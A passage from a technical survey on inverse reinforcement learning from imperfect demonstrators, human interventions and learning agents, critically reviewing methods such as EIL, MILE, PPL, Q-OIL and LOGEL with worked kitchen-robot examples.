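Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the feasible set. Kim and colleagues prove that it shrinks the set exactly when some reward that was still feasible would make the newcomer's behaviour worse than her declared bound allows. Ben meets this condition, because he would lose 1 if only the shelf counted. They also give a simpler test that is sufficient but not necessary: the new bound is smaller than the share of time the newcomer spends on combinations nobody had visited, divided by the number of combinations already visited. If the earlier demonstrators visited 100 combinations and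 the newcomer spends 20% of her time elsewhere, any bound below 0.002 passes this test.

### What the recovery theorems guarantee

Shrinking the set is useful only if the rewards that remain are right. Kim and colleagues measure the error as the most that truly optimal behaviour can lose under any reward still in the set. Their first theorem bounds this error by the distance between optimal behaviour and some mixture of the demonstrators, plus the demonstrators' own bounds averaged over that mixture. The guarantee is therefore strong only when the demonstrators, taken together, behave almost optimally.

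The second theorem guarantees an error of at most δ without requiring the demonstrators to resemble the optimum. It requires that, for every reward under which optimal behaviour loses more than δ, some demonstrator's bound rules that reward out. If δ is 0.1 and a demonstrator has a bound of 0.3, the theorem requires her to lose at least 0.2 under some correct reward, so that her bound is nearly exact. It also requires her to trail optimal behaviour by more under the wrong reward than under the correct one, and so by more than 0.2. Since optimal behaviour itself loses more than 0.1 under the wrong reward, she would lose more than 0.3, which exceeds her bound and rules the reward out.

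The demonstrators therefore have to cover the task between them. A reward function that gives the same reward to everything any of them did, and zero to everything else, makes them all optimal and fits any bounds. If nobody put the cup on the table, the bounds could not rule out that the table is worthless.

But coverage alone does not rule out every wrong reward. In the one-decision task, suppose the shelf and the sink are each worth 0.5 and the table is worth nothing. Ann and Ben then lose only 0.25 each, so this reward also fits both bounds. The table above excluded the wrong answers only because every reward in it had a single good place.

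Weak preferences are even harder to rule out. A constant reward makes every behaviour optimal, so it fits any set of bounds. A reward of 0.32 for the table and 0.34 each for the shelf and the sink is almost constant, and Ann and Ben lose 0.01 each under it. By the theorems' measure, this reward is nearly correct, because optimal behaviour loses only 0.02 under it, but a robot that maximises it never puts the cup on the table.

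The same argument limits the second theorem. In a task with one decision, δ can't be smaller than the smallest declared bound, because a wrong preference of that size always fits. A strong guarantee therefore requires at least one demonstrator with a small bound.

Kim and colleagues recognise that constant rewards are a problem. To address this, they choose from the feasible set the reward that most favours the average demonstrator over a baseline policy assumed to be much worse, such as random behaviour. With Ann and Ben, this correctly selects the table as the only rewarded place. But it also brings back an expert set (the demonstrators) and contrast samples (the baseline). In this small example, removing the bounds would not change the choice, because the table is the only place where Ann and Ben put the cup more often than a random robot would.

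### Where maximum entropy and rankings go wrong

The bounds matter more when most demonstrators are bad. Kim and colleagues construct a case with two options in which one person picks the right option almost every time and many others always pick the wrong one. Suppose the first person is right 99% of the time and has a bound of 0.01, while the others each have a bound of 1. The first person's bound alone limits any preference for the wrong option to about 0.01, however many others there are.

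A maximum entropy estimator adds up the evidence from everyone. If β is set to 5 for the careful person and 0.5 for the others, who always pick the worse option, 22 of them are enough for the estimator to score that option at least 0.5 higher. Collecting more data from the same people does not correct this. The failure comes partly from the assumed β, because someone who always picks the worse option is not Boltzmann-rational for any positive β. If β were zero for those people, their choices would not affect the estimate.

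Their counterexample for rankings, which has three options and four demonstrators, is less convincing. One demonstrator always picks the best option, two nearly always pick the middle one, and one always picks the worst. The learner sees three correct comparisons, each ranking one of the first three demonstrators above the last. The learner fits these comparisons best by giving the whole reward to the middle option, because two comparisons favour that option and only one favours the best.

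The construction leaves out the comparisons between the best demonstrator and the two middling ones. If the learner also sees those, the same method gives all the reward to the best option. The example therefore shows that an incomplete ranking can mislead a method such as T-REX, but it doesn't show that a complete ranking would. It also includes an optimal demonstrator, so it provides little evidence about records without one.

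### Portals and arithmetic

Kim and colleagues tested their method on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, which carry the agent from one square to another. In the first experiment, the first demonstrator knew how to use one portal, the second knew two, and so on up to the last, who knew all 20. In the second, each demonstrator knew a single, different portal. The numbers are the loss of optimal behaviour under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps:

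| Experiment | Demonstrators | Feasible set | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing knowledge | 1 | 0.428 | 0.594 |
| Growing knowledge | 20 | 0.002 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | 1 | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| One portal each | 20 | 0.043 | 0.550 |

The second experiment is closer to learning from data without experts, and in it the maximum entropy method learned almost nothing from the extra demonstrators. But a constant reward would get a perfect score of 0 on the measure used. The results would be stronger with a measure of how well an agent trained on the learned reward travels.

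They also trained a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score answers to arithmetic problems that require up to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five artificial demonstrators could use only one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. They tested whether the learned score ranked a correct answer above one with a single wrong tool. It did so 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% of the time with all five. The maximum entropy method averaged 32.3%.

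Part of this success comes from the choice of baseline, which wrote "unknown" for every tool. Every mistake the demonstrators made therefore also appeared in the baseline, so the two differed only in the demonstrators' correct calls. The maximum entropy method had no such comparison to learn from. Real demonstrators make mistakes that a baseline is unlikely to reproduce so exactly.

### Who supplies the bounds?

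Both experiments used a bound of 0.1 for every demonstrator, from the one who knew a single portal to the one who knew them all. The experiments therefore did not test the main idea, that knowing how good each demonstrator is helps the learner.

Someone has to supply that knowledge, and the scale of the numbers makes this difficult. The grid has 400 squares and five actions, so the average reward for each combination of square and action is 0.0005, and 0.1 is 200 times that. A teacher who can say that an attempt was "nearly right" has no obvious way to turn that judgement into such a number. When the bounds are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance on validation data. But this check requires another way to tell good behaviour from bad, which the learner lacks.

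The bounds exclude nothing if they are too loose, but they can exclude the true reward if they are too tight. Both recovery theorems assume that the true reward has not been excluded. Suppose someone mistakes Ann for an expert and gives her a bound of 0. The table and the shelf must then be equally good, and the selection step gives each of them a reward of 0.5, so the robot no longer has a reason to prefer the table. The error doesn't show up in the calculation, because the constant reward fits every set of bounds and so the feasible set is never empty.

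A teaching record usually contains comparisons rather than bounds. Kim and colleagues show how to add a comparison as a linear condition that one demonstrator must outperform another by at least a stated margin. A positive margin excludes the constant reward. If Ann outperforms Ben by 0.2 and Ben outperforms a third person by 0.3, the best and worst behaviour must differ by at least 0.5 under every remaining reward. But an ordinary preference has no stated margin, and if the margin is set to zero, the constant reward still fits.

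## Interventions and corrections: trajectories in which the teacher acts

When a teacher compares, ranks or scores attempts, the robot chooses every action. If she takes over the controls, she chooses some of them herself, which the chain-rule result did not allow for. A takeover differs from a label in three ways: the teacher supplies actions of her own, she chooses when to step in, and by not steping in at other times she suggests that the robot's behaviour then was acceptable.

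Suppose the robot lifts the cup from the counter, turns towards the room and drifts out over the desk. The teacher grabs the joystick, swings the cup back into the aisle and lets go. The parts of this trajectory support different conclusions:

| Stretch | What it suggests | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone: the robot lifts the cup and turns | these actions are acceptable | she may not have been watching |
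| Just before the takeover: the cup drifts over the laptop | these actions are bad, or lead somewhere bad | she may have reacted late |
| Correction: she swings the cup into the aisle | her actions are better than what the robot was about to do | she may steer badly, or stop at the first safe place |

The timing of a takeover can also show which parts of a task are hard. According to *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020), people tend to step in when a robot arm has trouble entering a bottleneck and to hand back control once it is through. The paper's method, intervention weighted regression, copies the recorded actions but weights them according to who was in control.

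### Turning a takeover into constraints

In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) proposed expert intervention learning (EIL), a method that uses all three stretches. It assumes that the teacher considers certain actions in certain states good enough. She leaves the robot alone while it keeps to these, even if she would have acted differently, and takes over to steer it back as soon as it strays.

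The robot learns a score Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. A higher score is worse, and the robot always takes the action with the lowest score. In a longer account, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, translate the stretches into constraints:

- Q(s, a) ≤ B for the actions the teacher left alone;
- Q(s, a) > B for the robot's last actions before the takeover and, optionally, the teacher's first actions after it;
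- Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for every action a the teacher took and every alternative a′ in the same state.

B separates good enough from bad. Its value is arbitrary, and Spencer and colleagues use 0. The last two constraints can both apply to the teacher's first actions, because while the cup is still over the laptop, every available action is bad and hers is the least bad.

Each violated constraint adds the size of the violation to the learner's loss, so a score of 0.3 for an action the teacher left alone adds 0.3. After each session the learner fits its scores to all the data collected so far, and the robot tries again. In one real and one simulated driving task, the method learned to avoid collisions from a few hundred samples of expert control, or about one minute of driving.

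EIL learns how to avoid being interrupted, but not the whole task. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the value of an action is its reward plus the value of what follows, so a learner that knows where actions lead can calculate rewards from values. EIL's scores do not have to satisfy this rule, so a reward function cannot be recovered from them. In the kitchen example, the robot would learn that carrying the cup over the laptop is bad, but it would not learn how bad it is.

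Someone also has to decide where the bad stretch begins. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, object that this setting needs careful tuning. They train a network to give the teacher's actions a value of 1 and the robot's overridden actions −1. From all the recorded steps, the network also learns that an action is worth slightly less than the best action available in the next state. Values therefore spread backwards from the takeovers, and nobody has to specify when the robot first went wrong. The steps where the teacher did not intervene show how the environment responds to actions, but the learner doesn't have to copy them. A four-legged robot and a wheeled one each learned a task this way within 15 minutes.

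### Modelling the decision to intervene

EIL draws a sharp line between good enough and bad. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, treat the takeover as a choice with a probability. They assume that the teacher compares what she would do with what she expects the robot to do, since she has to decide before she sees its next action. She takes over with probability

Φ(Q(s, a_h) − E[Q(s, a_r)] − c).

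Here Q is a value, so higher is better. a_h is the action she would take, E[Q(s, a_r)] is the average value of the actions she expects from the robot, and c is the effort of intervening. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference into a probability. She is more likely to intervene if the robot is heading for a glass jar than for a plastic one, because a mistake would do more damage.

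This makes the decision to intervene informative in a way that a perfect demonstration is not. Suppose the robot is at the counter and the teacher expects it to reach the table by crossing the desk, while she would take the aisle. If the desk penalty is 1 point, the aisle is better by 1, and with c = 2 she intervenes 16% of the time. If the penalty is 10 points, the aisle is better by 10, and she intervenes almost every time. When the two penalties are equally likely, her decision supplies 0.67 bits about which is right. It is this informative because she is reluctant to intervene. If intervening took no effort (c = 0), she would intervene 84% of the time even for the small penalty, and her decision would supply only 0.08 bits.

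The robot knows neither her values nor her expectations, so MILE trains two networks together. One is a policy that represents how she would act, and the other represents what she expects the robot to do. The model assumes that her own actions are Boltzmann-rational, which means that differences in value equal differences in log-probability:

Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′) = ln π(a | s) − ln π(a′ | s).

The networks can therefore learn from every step of the trajectory, including those where the teacher did nothing. Korkmaz and Bıyık keep only the policy, but by this equation the policy also contains an estimate of how much better one action is than another. The scale of that estimate depends on c, which they set by hand for each task, to values between 3 and 150.

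In four simulated tasks with 15 training episodes each, MILE matched or beat the competing methods. However, the simulated people decided when to intervene using MILE's own formula, which favours MILE. The test with a real robot arm and a real person is better evidence. The arm had to fit an eight-sided block through a matching hole, and its initial policy, trained on 120 human demonstrations, was not good enough to do this. After four rounds of three trajectories each, the arm succeeded 80% of the time with MILE, while the competing methods barely improved.

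In a further study with ten participants, MILE predicted takeovers better than an ordinary neural network. But its formula uses only the current state, and Korkmaz and Bıyık note that people may wait to see whether the robot recovers before taking over.

### One takeover, several preferences

A takeover also implies a comparison, since the teacher apparently prefers her action to the robot's in that state. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, extend this comparison to states the robot never reached. Their method, PPL, works as follows:

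1. A program predicts where the robot will be over the next ten steps if it keeps repeating its current action, and shows this path to the teacher.
2. If the path looks dangerous, she takes over.
3. The program records that she prefers her action to the robot's, in the current state and in each of the next L predicted states.
4. The policy learns to copy her actions and to fit the recorded preferences under a Bradley–Terry model, in which log-probabilities of actions take the place of returns.

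If a car is drifting towards a traffic cone and the teacher steers left, L = 4 gives the learner four extra comparisons from positions closer to the cone. The program computes these from the takeover by assuming that the same correction would still be right a few steps later, so they add no information about what the teacher wants.

Cai and colleagues prove a bound that shows how this assumption affects the robot's performance. The teacher's return exceeds the robot's by at most order √(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist. Here ε measures how badly the policy fits the preferences, δ_pref measures how far the recorded preferences differ from those the teacher would actually have in the predicted states, and δ_dist measures how far the states in the preference data differ from those the robot visits. A larger L covers more of the dangerous states but makes the recorded preferences less accurate. In a driving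 simulator, L = 4 worked best.

The table gives results from that simulator with a real human teacher. Proxy value propagation is an earlier version of Peng and colleagues' method.

| Method | Steps under human control | Success rate in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| PPL | 2,900 of 10,000 | 76% |
| Proxy value propagation | 4,900 of 10,000 | 46% |
| Intervention weighted regression | 5,200 of 10,000 | 23% |
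| EIL | 6,900 of 10,000 | 1% |
| Behavioural cloning | 20,000 of 20,000 | 0% |

EIL did surprisingly poorly for a method that had already worked on a real car. The harder task or the settings may be the reason, since EIL depends on where the bad stretch begins. In separate tests with a simulated expert, PPL succeeded 81% of the time. This fell to 42% without the predicted preferences and to 4% with the preferences alone, so PPL relies heavily on copying the teacher. Cai and colleagues assume that the teacher always knows the best correction and carries it out accurately.

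PPL is not strictly model-free, because it has to predict future states. A simple formula for the car's motion, which treats all other traffic as stationary, worked almost as well as the full simulator (78% against 81%).

### How people actually intervene

In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) tested the common assumptions that people react to the robot's current action and that their corrections are nearly optimal. Eight people with teleoperation experience supervised a simulated arm while it learned three manipulation tasks, and controlled it for about 40,000 of the roughly 200,000 recorded steps. The researchers trained a strong policy for each task and used its value estimates to judge every action.

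Takeovers tended to come after a lack of recent progress, when the estimated value of the robot's situation had stopped rising or begun to fall. The robot's actions were about as good at the moment of a takeover as they were elsewhere. A rule based on progress detected 61% of takeovers in held-out data, compared with 45% for a rule based on the current action. But when the progress rule predicted a takeover, it was right only 17.5% of the time.

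The result may partly reflect the set-up. Participants intervened when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress, and the tasks rewarded only completion. No participant had to protect an object such as a laptop, and a teacher who does may react to a single dangerous move.

The person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9% of corrections. If the learner knows nothing else about the two actions, a preference label this unreliable provides between 0.001 and 0.12 bits, compared with 0.53 bits for the teacher who is right 90% of the time. Information can add up over the many steps of a takeover, but only if the person's mistakes are not all biased in the same direction.

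The researchers estimated that the average action in a correction left the robot needing 3.16 times as many steps to finish as the best action would have, compared with 1.91 times for ordinary human demonstrations. About 30% of takeovers left the robot further from its goal than before. One likely reason for the gap is that demonstrators start from a normal position, while correctors start wherever the robot got stuck. The estimates may also undervalue strategies that the reference policy seldom used, such as grasping an object from the other side.

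These findings weaken results that rely on simulated teachers. When Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked six learning methods, the ranking depended on what prompted the simulated person to intervene. A simulated person who reacted to stalled progress gave the same ranking as four real people, while one who reacted to bad actions favoured a method that imitates corrections.

People's willingness to intervene also depends on the robot's past performance. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people each supervise a real robot arm through 64 attempts to put coloured shapes in matching holes. Without help, the arm would have succeeded in 25% of attempts for half the participants and 75% for the other half. Participants believed the arm was learning from them, but it followed a script.

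People corrected the competent robot earlier than the incompetent one, at least when the arm moved efficiently or made its goal obvious. When the goal was obvious, they corrected the competent robot with 16% of its path remaining and the incompetent one with only 4% remaining. Wang and colleagues had expected people to trust the competent robot and correct it later. They suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt.

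The robot is still incompetent in the early attempts of a teaching record, so the teacher may step in only at the very end. The robot will then have taken both good and bad actions before the takeover, and a learner that marks only the last moments as bad will wrongly count some mistakes as approved.

Wang and colleagues also varied the legibility of the arm's motion, which is how early an observer can tell where it is going. They found no significant effect on how accurately people judged whether a correction was needed. Greater physical effort was associated with slightly more precise corrections, but this association was weaker when an incompetent robot moved legibly than when it took the most efficient path.

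### What silence means

The same study shows how much a learner can trust the absence of a correction. The table's first two rows are averages from the study, and the third is derived from them.

| | Incompetent robot | Competent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected needlessly | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Failures among the uncorrected attempts | 26% | 1% |

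Without correction, the incompetent robot would have failed 48 of its 64 attempts and succeeded in 16. At these rates, a participant left about 5.4 of the failures and 15.7 of the successes alone, so about a quarter of the uncorrected attempts were failures.

Wang and colleagues report very different figures for the third row, 4.1% for the incompetent robot and 7.1% for the competent one, and conclude that silence is less trustworthy when the robot is competent. Those figures do not fit the study's other averages. If the first two rows are right, silence is much less trustworthy when the robot is incompetent, which weakens the case for treating the uncorrected parts of early attempts as approved.

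The fact that a teacher didn't intervene is even less informative if she may not have been watching. In the earlier example, the teacher's reluctance to intervene revealed the size of the desk penalty. If she lets the robot cross the desk, a learner that assumes she was watching becomes almost certain that the penalty is 1 point rather than 10. But if she looks away 30% of the time, the correct probability that it is 1 point is only 0.75. If the log also recorded whether she was looking at the robot, the learner could tell whether she chose not to intervene or wasn't watching.

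Silence can also mean disapproval. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* points out that some trainers stay silent when an action is right and others when it is wrong. Suppose two teachers give feedback without touching the controls. Ann praises 80% of the robot's good moves and ignores its bad ones, while Ben criticises 80% of the bad moves and ignores the good ones. If a move is equally likely to be good or bad beforehand, silence from Ann lowers the probability that it was good to 0.17, and silence from Ben raises it to 0.83. A learner that cannot tell which of them is teaching must leave the probability at 0.5.

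The learner can infer the teacher's habits from the rest of the record. Plenty of praise and no criticism suggests someone like Ann, and the learner can then reinterpret her earlier silences. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, include such habits in their model of the teacher, instead of treating feedback as a numerical reward that means the same thing whoever gives it. Their user studies found that people teach in different ways, and that modelling these differences can speed up learning.

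Ann's style has less effect in a takeover system, because a teacher who wants to stop a bad action has to intervene. But what we can infer when she doesn't intervene still depends on how patient and attentive she is and how hard the controls are to reach.

### When a correction is a small expert demonstration

A correction can be expert behaviour even in a bad attempt, because the correction only has to be good from the point where it starts. Once the original kitchen robot is over the desk, its best option is to go straight to the table. A teacher who steers it there demonstrates the rest of the task perfectly, although the whole attempt earns 1 point instead of 2.

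An IRL algorithm can use such a correction as expert data if it treats the takeover as the start of a new trajectory and accounts for the fact that the robot chose the starting point. Otherwise, an algorithm that matches how often experts visit each state could infer from several corrections that she likes the cup to be over the desk.

The teacher also has to aim her correction at the goal. Under EIL's assumptions, she only steers the robot back to where its behaviour is good enough. If she moves the cup into the aisle and lets go, a learner that treats the place where she let go as her goal will leave the cup hovering there. Her correction is good evidence that the aisle is better than the desk, but it doesn't show that the cup belongs on the table.

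As with demonstrations, even a skilled person's correction may differ from what she wants the machine to do. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) describes a driver who pressed the accelerator four times while an automatic system slowed the car for two lower speed limits. Copying the four presses would have made the ride jerkier, but the driver explained afterwards that the car should have slowed down later and more smoothly.

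Schwager and colleagues therefore try to approximate the driver's intention. Their program extends each press backwards in time by half its length, up to three seconds, because people react late. It then averages the driver's speed with the system's original speed, because people overreact. In a simulator study with 43 participants, drivers were more satisfied with the adapted system than with the original and intervened less often. The study did not compare the program with one that copies drivers exactly, so it does not show how much these adjustments helped.

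A correction that is too clumsy to copy may still show the robot where to explore. Q-OIL, a learning method that Teegavarapu and colleagues built on their findings, gives the robot a bonus for each step under human control. It doesn't count the bonus toward the value of earlier steps, so the robot doesn't learn to get stuck in order to be rescued. The bonus has less effect as takeovers become rarer.

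On a two-armed robot, Q-OIL put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of attempts, while a method that combined imitation with ordinary reinforcement learning never completed the task. Methods based on imitation were competitive, though, when the corrections were simulated and perfect. Q-OIL can rely so little on the teacher because it also receives a reward whenever the robot succeeds. This reward defines the goal, and the corrections help the robot reach it faster.

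## Inferring a reward from the course of someone's learning

A teacher who takes over the joystick ten times will probably steer better the tenth time than the first. Most IRL methods ignore this improvement because they assume that whoever produced the trajectories behaved the same way throughout. But if each policy in a sequence improves on the last, the direction of change shows what the learner is trying to achieve, even when every policy is poor.

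Suppose a trainee practises carrying the cup and always leaves it either on the table or in the sink. The table earns 2 points and the sink earns none, but she starts with a habit of using the sink. In four practice sessions, she chooses the table 20%, 26%, 34% and 44% of the time. When the sessions are pooled, she chooses the table in only 31% of attempts, so an algorithm using the pooled data with β = 1 estimates that the sink is worth 0.8 points more. An observer who assumes that she is improving can infer from the first two sessions that she prefers the table, even though she chooses the sink more often in all four.

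A change is harder to measure than an average. With ten attempts per session, the rise of 24 percentage points from the first session to the last has a standard error of 20 points, so it could easily be luck. A hundred attempts per session would reduce the standard error to 6 points. The trainee might also have changed her behaviour for a reason unrelated to her aim, for instance because dirty dishes were piling up in the sink. An observer therefore needs a model of how she learns.

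### Inverting one improvement

*Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) describes a girl called Alice who learns a Japanese board game by playing against her grandfather. Her friend Bob, who speaks no Japanese, tries to work out the aim of the game by watching her improve. He sees her states and actions but not her rewards, and he hopes to end up playing better than she does.

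Their model of the learner is soft policy improvement. The learner starts with a policy π₁ and moves to a new policy

π₂(a | s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a) / α).

Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then continuing with the old policy π₁, plus a bonus for keeping later choices varied. The constant α plays the role of 1/β, so a larger α means more random behaviour. Jacq and colleagues prove that the two policies then determine a reward:

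r̄(s, a) = α ln π₂(a | s) + αγ E[KL(π₁(· | s′) ‖ π₂(· | s′))].

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how much the learner's behaviour changed in the next state s′. The recovered reward r̄ differs from the true reward only by potential shaping, so both have the same best policy.

An example shows why the formula needs the old policy. Suppose the trainee can leave the cup on the shelf immediately for 1 point, or step into the aisle and go on to either the table for 2 points or the sink for 0. At first she is clumsy and ends up at the sink 90% of the time when she enters the aisle. After one soft improvement (with α = γ = 1), she gets from the aisle to the table 88% of the time. But she still chooses the shelf over the aisle 62% of the time, because that choice was based on her old clumsiness. If we inferred the reward from her new policy alone, the shelf would look 0.6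 points better than the trip to the table. The KL term adds 1.6 points for stepping into the aisle, where her behaviour changed, which correctly puts the trip to the table 1 point ahead.

The formula assumes that the learner makes each soft improvement in full. In a task with a single decision there is no next state, so the KL term disappears and one soft improvement takes the learner to her final policy. With α = 1, the trainee from the first example would jump from 20% to 88%. She improves gradually instead, so the formula gives the sink the higher reward in every session, including the last. When a learner takes small steps, the formula can therefore rank the actions in the wrong order.

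### Tests on learning programs

In a small grid world, Jacq and colleagues first gave the observer two exact policies. One was random and scored −19.7, and the other, a soft improvement on it, scored 0.72. An agent trained on the recovered reward scored 5.68, the highest possible score.

They then replaced the exact policies with 1,000 sampled moves per improvement and varied how the learner improved:

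| Learner's method | Improvements observed | Learner's best score | Observer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft policy iteration | 3 | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Soft value iteration | 20 | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning | 50 | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random improvements | 10 | 1.76 | 3.95 |

The observer did better than the learner in three cases and slightly worse with Q-learning, though that difference was within the spread between runs. The random improvements are an easier test than their name suggests, because Jacq and colleagues produced them by mixing random behaviour with the optimal policy.

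For simulated robots, Jacq and colleagues represented the reward with a neural network and used recorded moves instead of a model of the environment. They stopped the learners early, which left room for improvement. On a scale where 0 is the first observed policy and 1 the last, the observer reached 1.54 on Reacher, 1.53 on Ant and 1.40 on HalfCheetah, but −0.99 on Hopper. They suspect that the Hopper observer wrongly inferred that falling over was rewarding, since the robot often fell early in training.

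Training the reward network on the sequence alone gave rewards that failed in unfamiliar states, so the paper first sets the reward for each action to its log-probability under a copy of the learner's last policy. This treats the last policy as an expert, and the paper doesn't report how well that starting point works by itself. The robot results may therefore depend less on the course of learning than the grid results do.

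### Following the gradient

Gradual learning is easier to handle with the model that Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, propose. They assume that the learner adjusts her policy in the direction that increases her expected return fastest. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, each update is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + ηₜ ∇ψ(θₜ) ω.

Here θ contains the policy's parameters, η is the learning rate and ω contains the reward weights. ψ(θ) is the expected discounted total of each feature, and ∇ψ(θ) is the rate at which these totals change with θ. An observer who knows everything except ω can find ω by least-squares regression, which chooses the weights whose predicted updates are closest to the actual ones.

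For the trainee with two options, let θ be the log-odds of choosing the table. If she chooses it with probability p, a small increase in θ raises p at a rate of p(1 − p), which is 0.16 at p = 0.2. Between the first two sessions her log-odds rise by 0.32, from −1.39 to −1.07. With a learning rate of 1, the table must be worth 0.32 / 0.16 = 2 points more than the sink, which is the true difference. An observer who doesn't know the learning rate can still tell which option she prefers, but not how strongly, because a fast learner with a weak preference looks the same as a slow learner with a strong one.

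In practice, the observer has only trajectories, grouped into batches by the policy that produced them. Ramponi and colleagues' method, LOGEL, first fits a policy to each batch by behavioural cloning. It then estimates the gradients from the same trajectories, without a model of the environment, and alternates between estimating the learning rates and the reward weights until both converge.

Their error bound shrinks as the observer gets more trajectories from each policy. Watching more updates also shrinks it, but not to zero, because errors in the estimated gradients bias the regression. This remaining error made no visible difference in their grid-world test. The number of updates is limited anyway, since a learner who reaches the best policy stops changing.

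In a grid with five kinds of region, LOGEL recovered the reward weights from four types of learner, including three that did not explicitly follow a gradient. Jacq and colleagues' method failed on the one that did, as the two-option example would suggest, and needed more updates than LOGEL for two of the others. On Hopper, LOGEL found a useful reward and their method again failed. But LOGEL had to weigh only two hand-picked features, distance moved and effort, while theirs had to learn a neural network.

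Ramponi and colleagues argue that their assumption suits people better, because human learners make mistakes and sometimes get worse before they get better. A gradient step that is too large can also reduce performance, and LOGEL allows for this. But their experiments used only learning programs.

### When the policy changes after every attempt

LOGEL needs batches of trajectories from the same policy, but a learner who adjusts after every attempt produces only one trajectory per policy. Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, handle this by grouping consecutive attempts:

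1. The program divides the record into bundles of 15 trajectories and fits one policy to each bundle.
2. It measures how the policy's parameters change from one bundle to the next.
3. It trains a neural network to assign rewards that would have produced those changes under REINFORCE, a simple gradient-based learning algorithm.

The neural network replaces LOGEL's hand-picked features, but using it requires the observer to know the learning rate, which must be small, and to see every state and action.

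The size of a bundle involves a trade-off, because a larger one contains more data but mixes policies that differ more. Sivakumar and colleagues bound the expected squared error of the fitted policy by

4γ(B − 1)ε / (1 − γ) + 4 ln(|Π| / δ) / (BT) + 2ε²(B − 1)².

B is the number of trajectories in a bundle, T is the number of moves in each, and ε is the most the policy can change between consecutive trajectories. |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and δ sets the confidence level. Only the middle term falls as B grows.

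This bound is of little use for the paper's own experiment, in which γ was 0.999 and B was 15. These values make the first term about 56,000ε. Since the squared error cannot exceed 1, the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.00002. At that rate, no action's probability could change by more than about 9 percentage points over all 5,000 trajectories, which is too little for an agent that learns a task from scratch. The proof also assumes that the policies in a bundle are independent, although each one develops from the last.

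In the experiment, the learner had to cross a 7 × 7 grid to a goal worth 20 points, and every other square took away between 2 and 5 points. An agent trained on the recovered reward scored 57.8 on average, about the same as one trained on the true reward (57.5). The recovered reward was least certain for squares that the learner rarely visited. When the observer guessed the wrong size for the learner's policy network, the agent's score sometimes did not drop and at worst fell to 46.9.

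The first 750 trajectories were enough to recover the rough shape of the reward. This supports the idea that an observer can infer a learner's aim before the learner achieves it, but the evidence covers only one small grid and a learner whose update rule the observer already knew.

### Less specific assumptions

A film service may have to learn a viewer's taste without knowing her update rule, while she is still trying different genres and hasn't yet discovered that she likes thrillers. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) use this example to ask what an observer can infer from less specific assumptions about how she learns.

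Their weakest assumption is vanishing regret. A learner's regret after T choices is the reward she would have earned by making the best choice every time, minus the reward she earned. It vanishes if her average regret per choice tends to zero as T grows.

With such a learner, the observer can recover the best action by assigning a reward of 1 to the learner's last action and 0 to every other action. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and her regret is at most f(T), the actions the observer picks lose at most 1 + f(T) in total. With several states, the observer does the same in each, and the 1 in this bound becomes the number of states. The observer is copying the learner one step late, so it finds the best action only as fast as she does.

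An observer cannot recover the rest of the reward. Suppose there are two actions and the learner always takes the first. She has no regret whether the rewards are 1 and 0 or both 0.5. An observer who guesses 0.75 and 0.25 is wrong by 0.35 in either case, and no other guess has a smaller worst-case error. More data do not help, because she will never try the second action.

The learner in this proof is a perfect demonstrator who never learns anything, and the result is the familiar reward ambiguity. Vanishing regret doesn't exclude her, so it can't guarantee more than perfect demonstrations would. It also barely constrains the early part of a record. If the regret bound is 10√T and each wrong choice adds 1 point of regret, a learner could choose wrongly in all of her first 100 attempts, and could even move further towards the wrong option as she did so.

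The second assumption is that the learner makes Boltzmann-rational choices based on her current estimate of the reward, with a fixed, known β, and that this estimate converges to the truth. The observer can then count how often she takes each action and convert the frequencies into rewards. With two actions, the estimated difference in reward is the log-odds of choosing one over the other, divided by β.

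Suppose β is 1 and the true difference is 2 points. The learner picks at random for her first 100 choices and takes the better action 88% of the time afterwards. After 1,000 choices the estimated difference is 1.68, and after 10,000 it is 1.96. The calculation ignores the order of her choices, so it does not use the direction in which her behaviour changes. The estimate improves because her early mistakes become a negligible share of the record. The error bound applies only once she has tried every action, and it is weak if she takes some very rarely.

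In tasks with several states, the same method estimates how much better one action is than another in each state. The table shows what Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved and what they left open, for tasks with one state or several:

| What the observer tries to recover | Vanishing regret | Convergence to Boltzmann-rational choice |
|---|---|---|
| The best action | possible | conjectured |
| The Boltzmann policy for the true reward | impossible | conjectured |
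| The reward, or the value of each action | impossible | possible |

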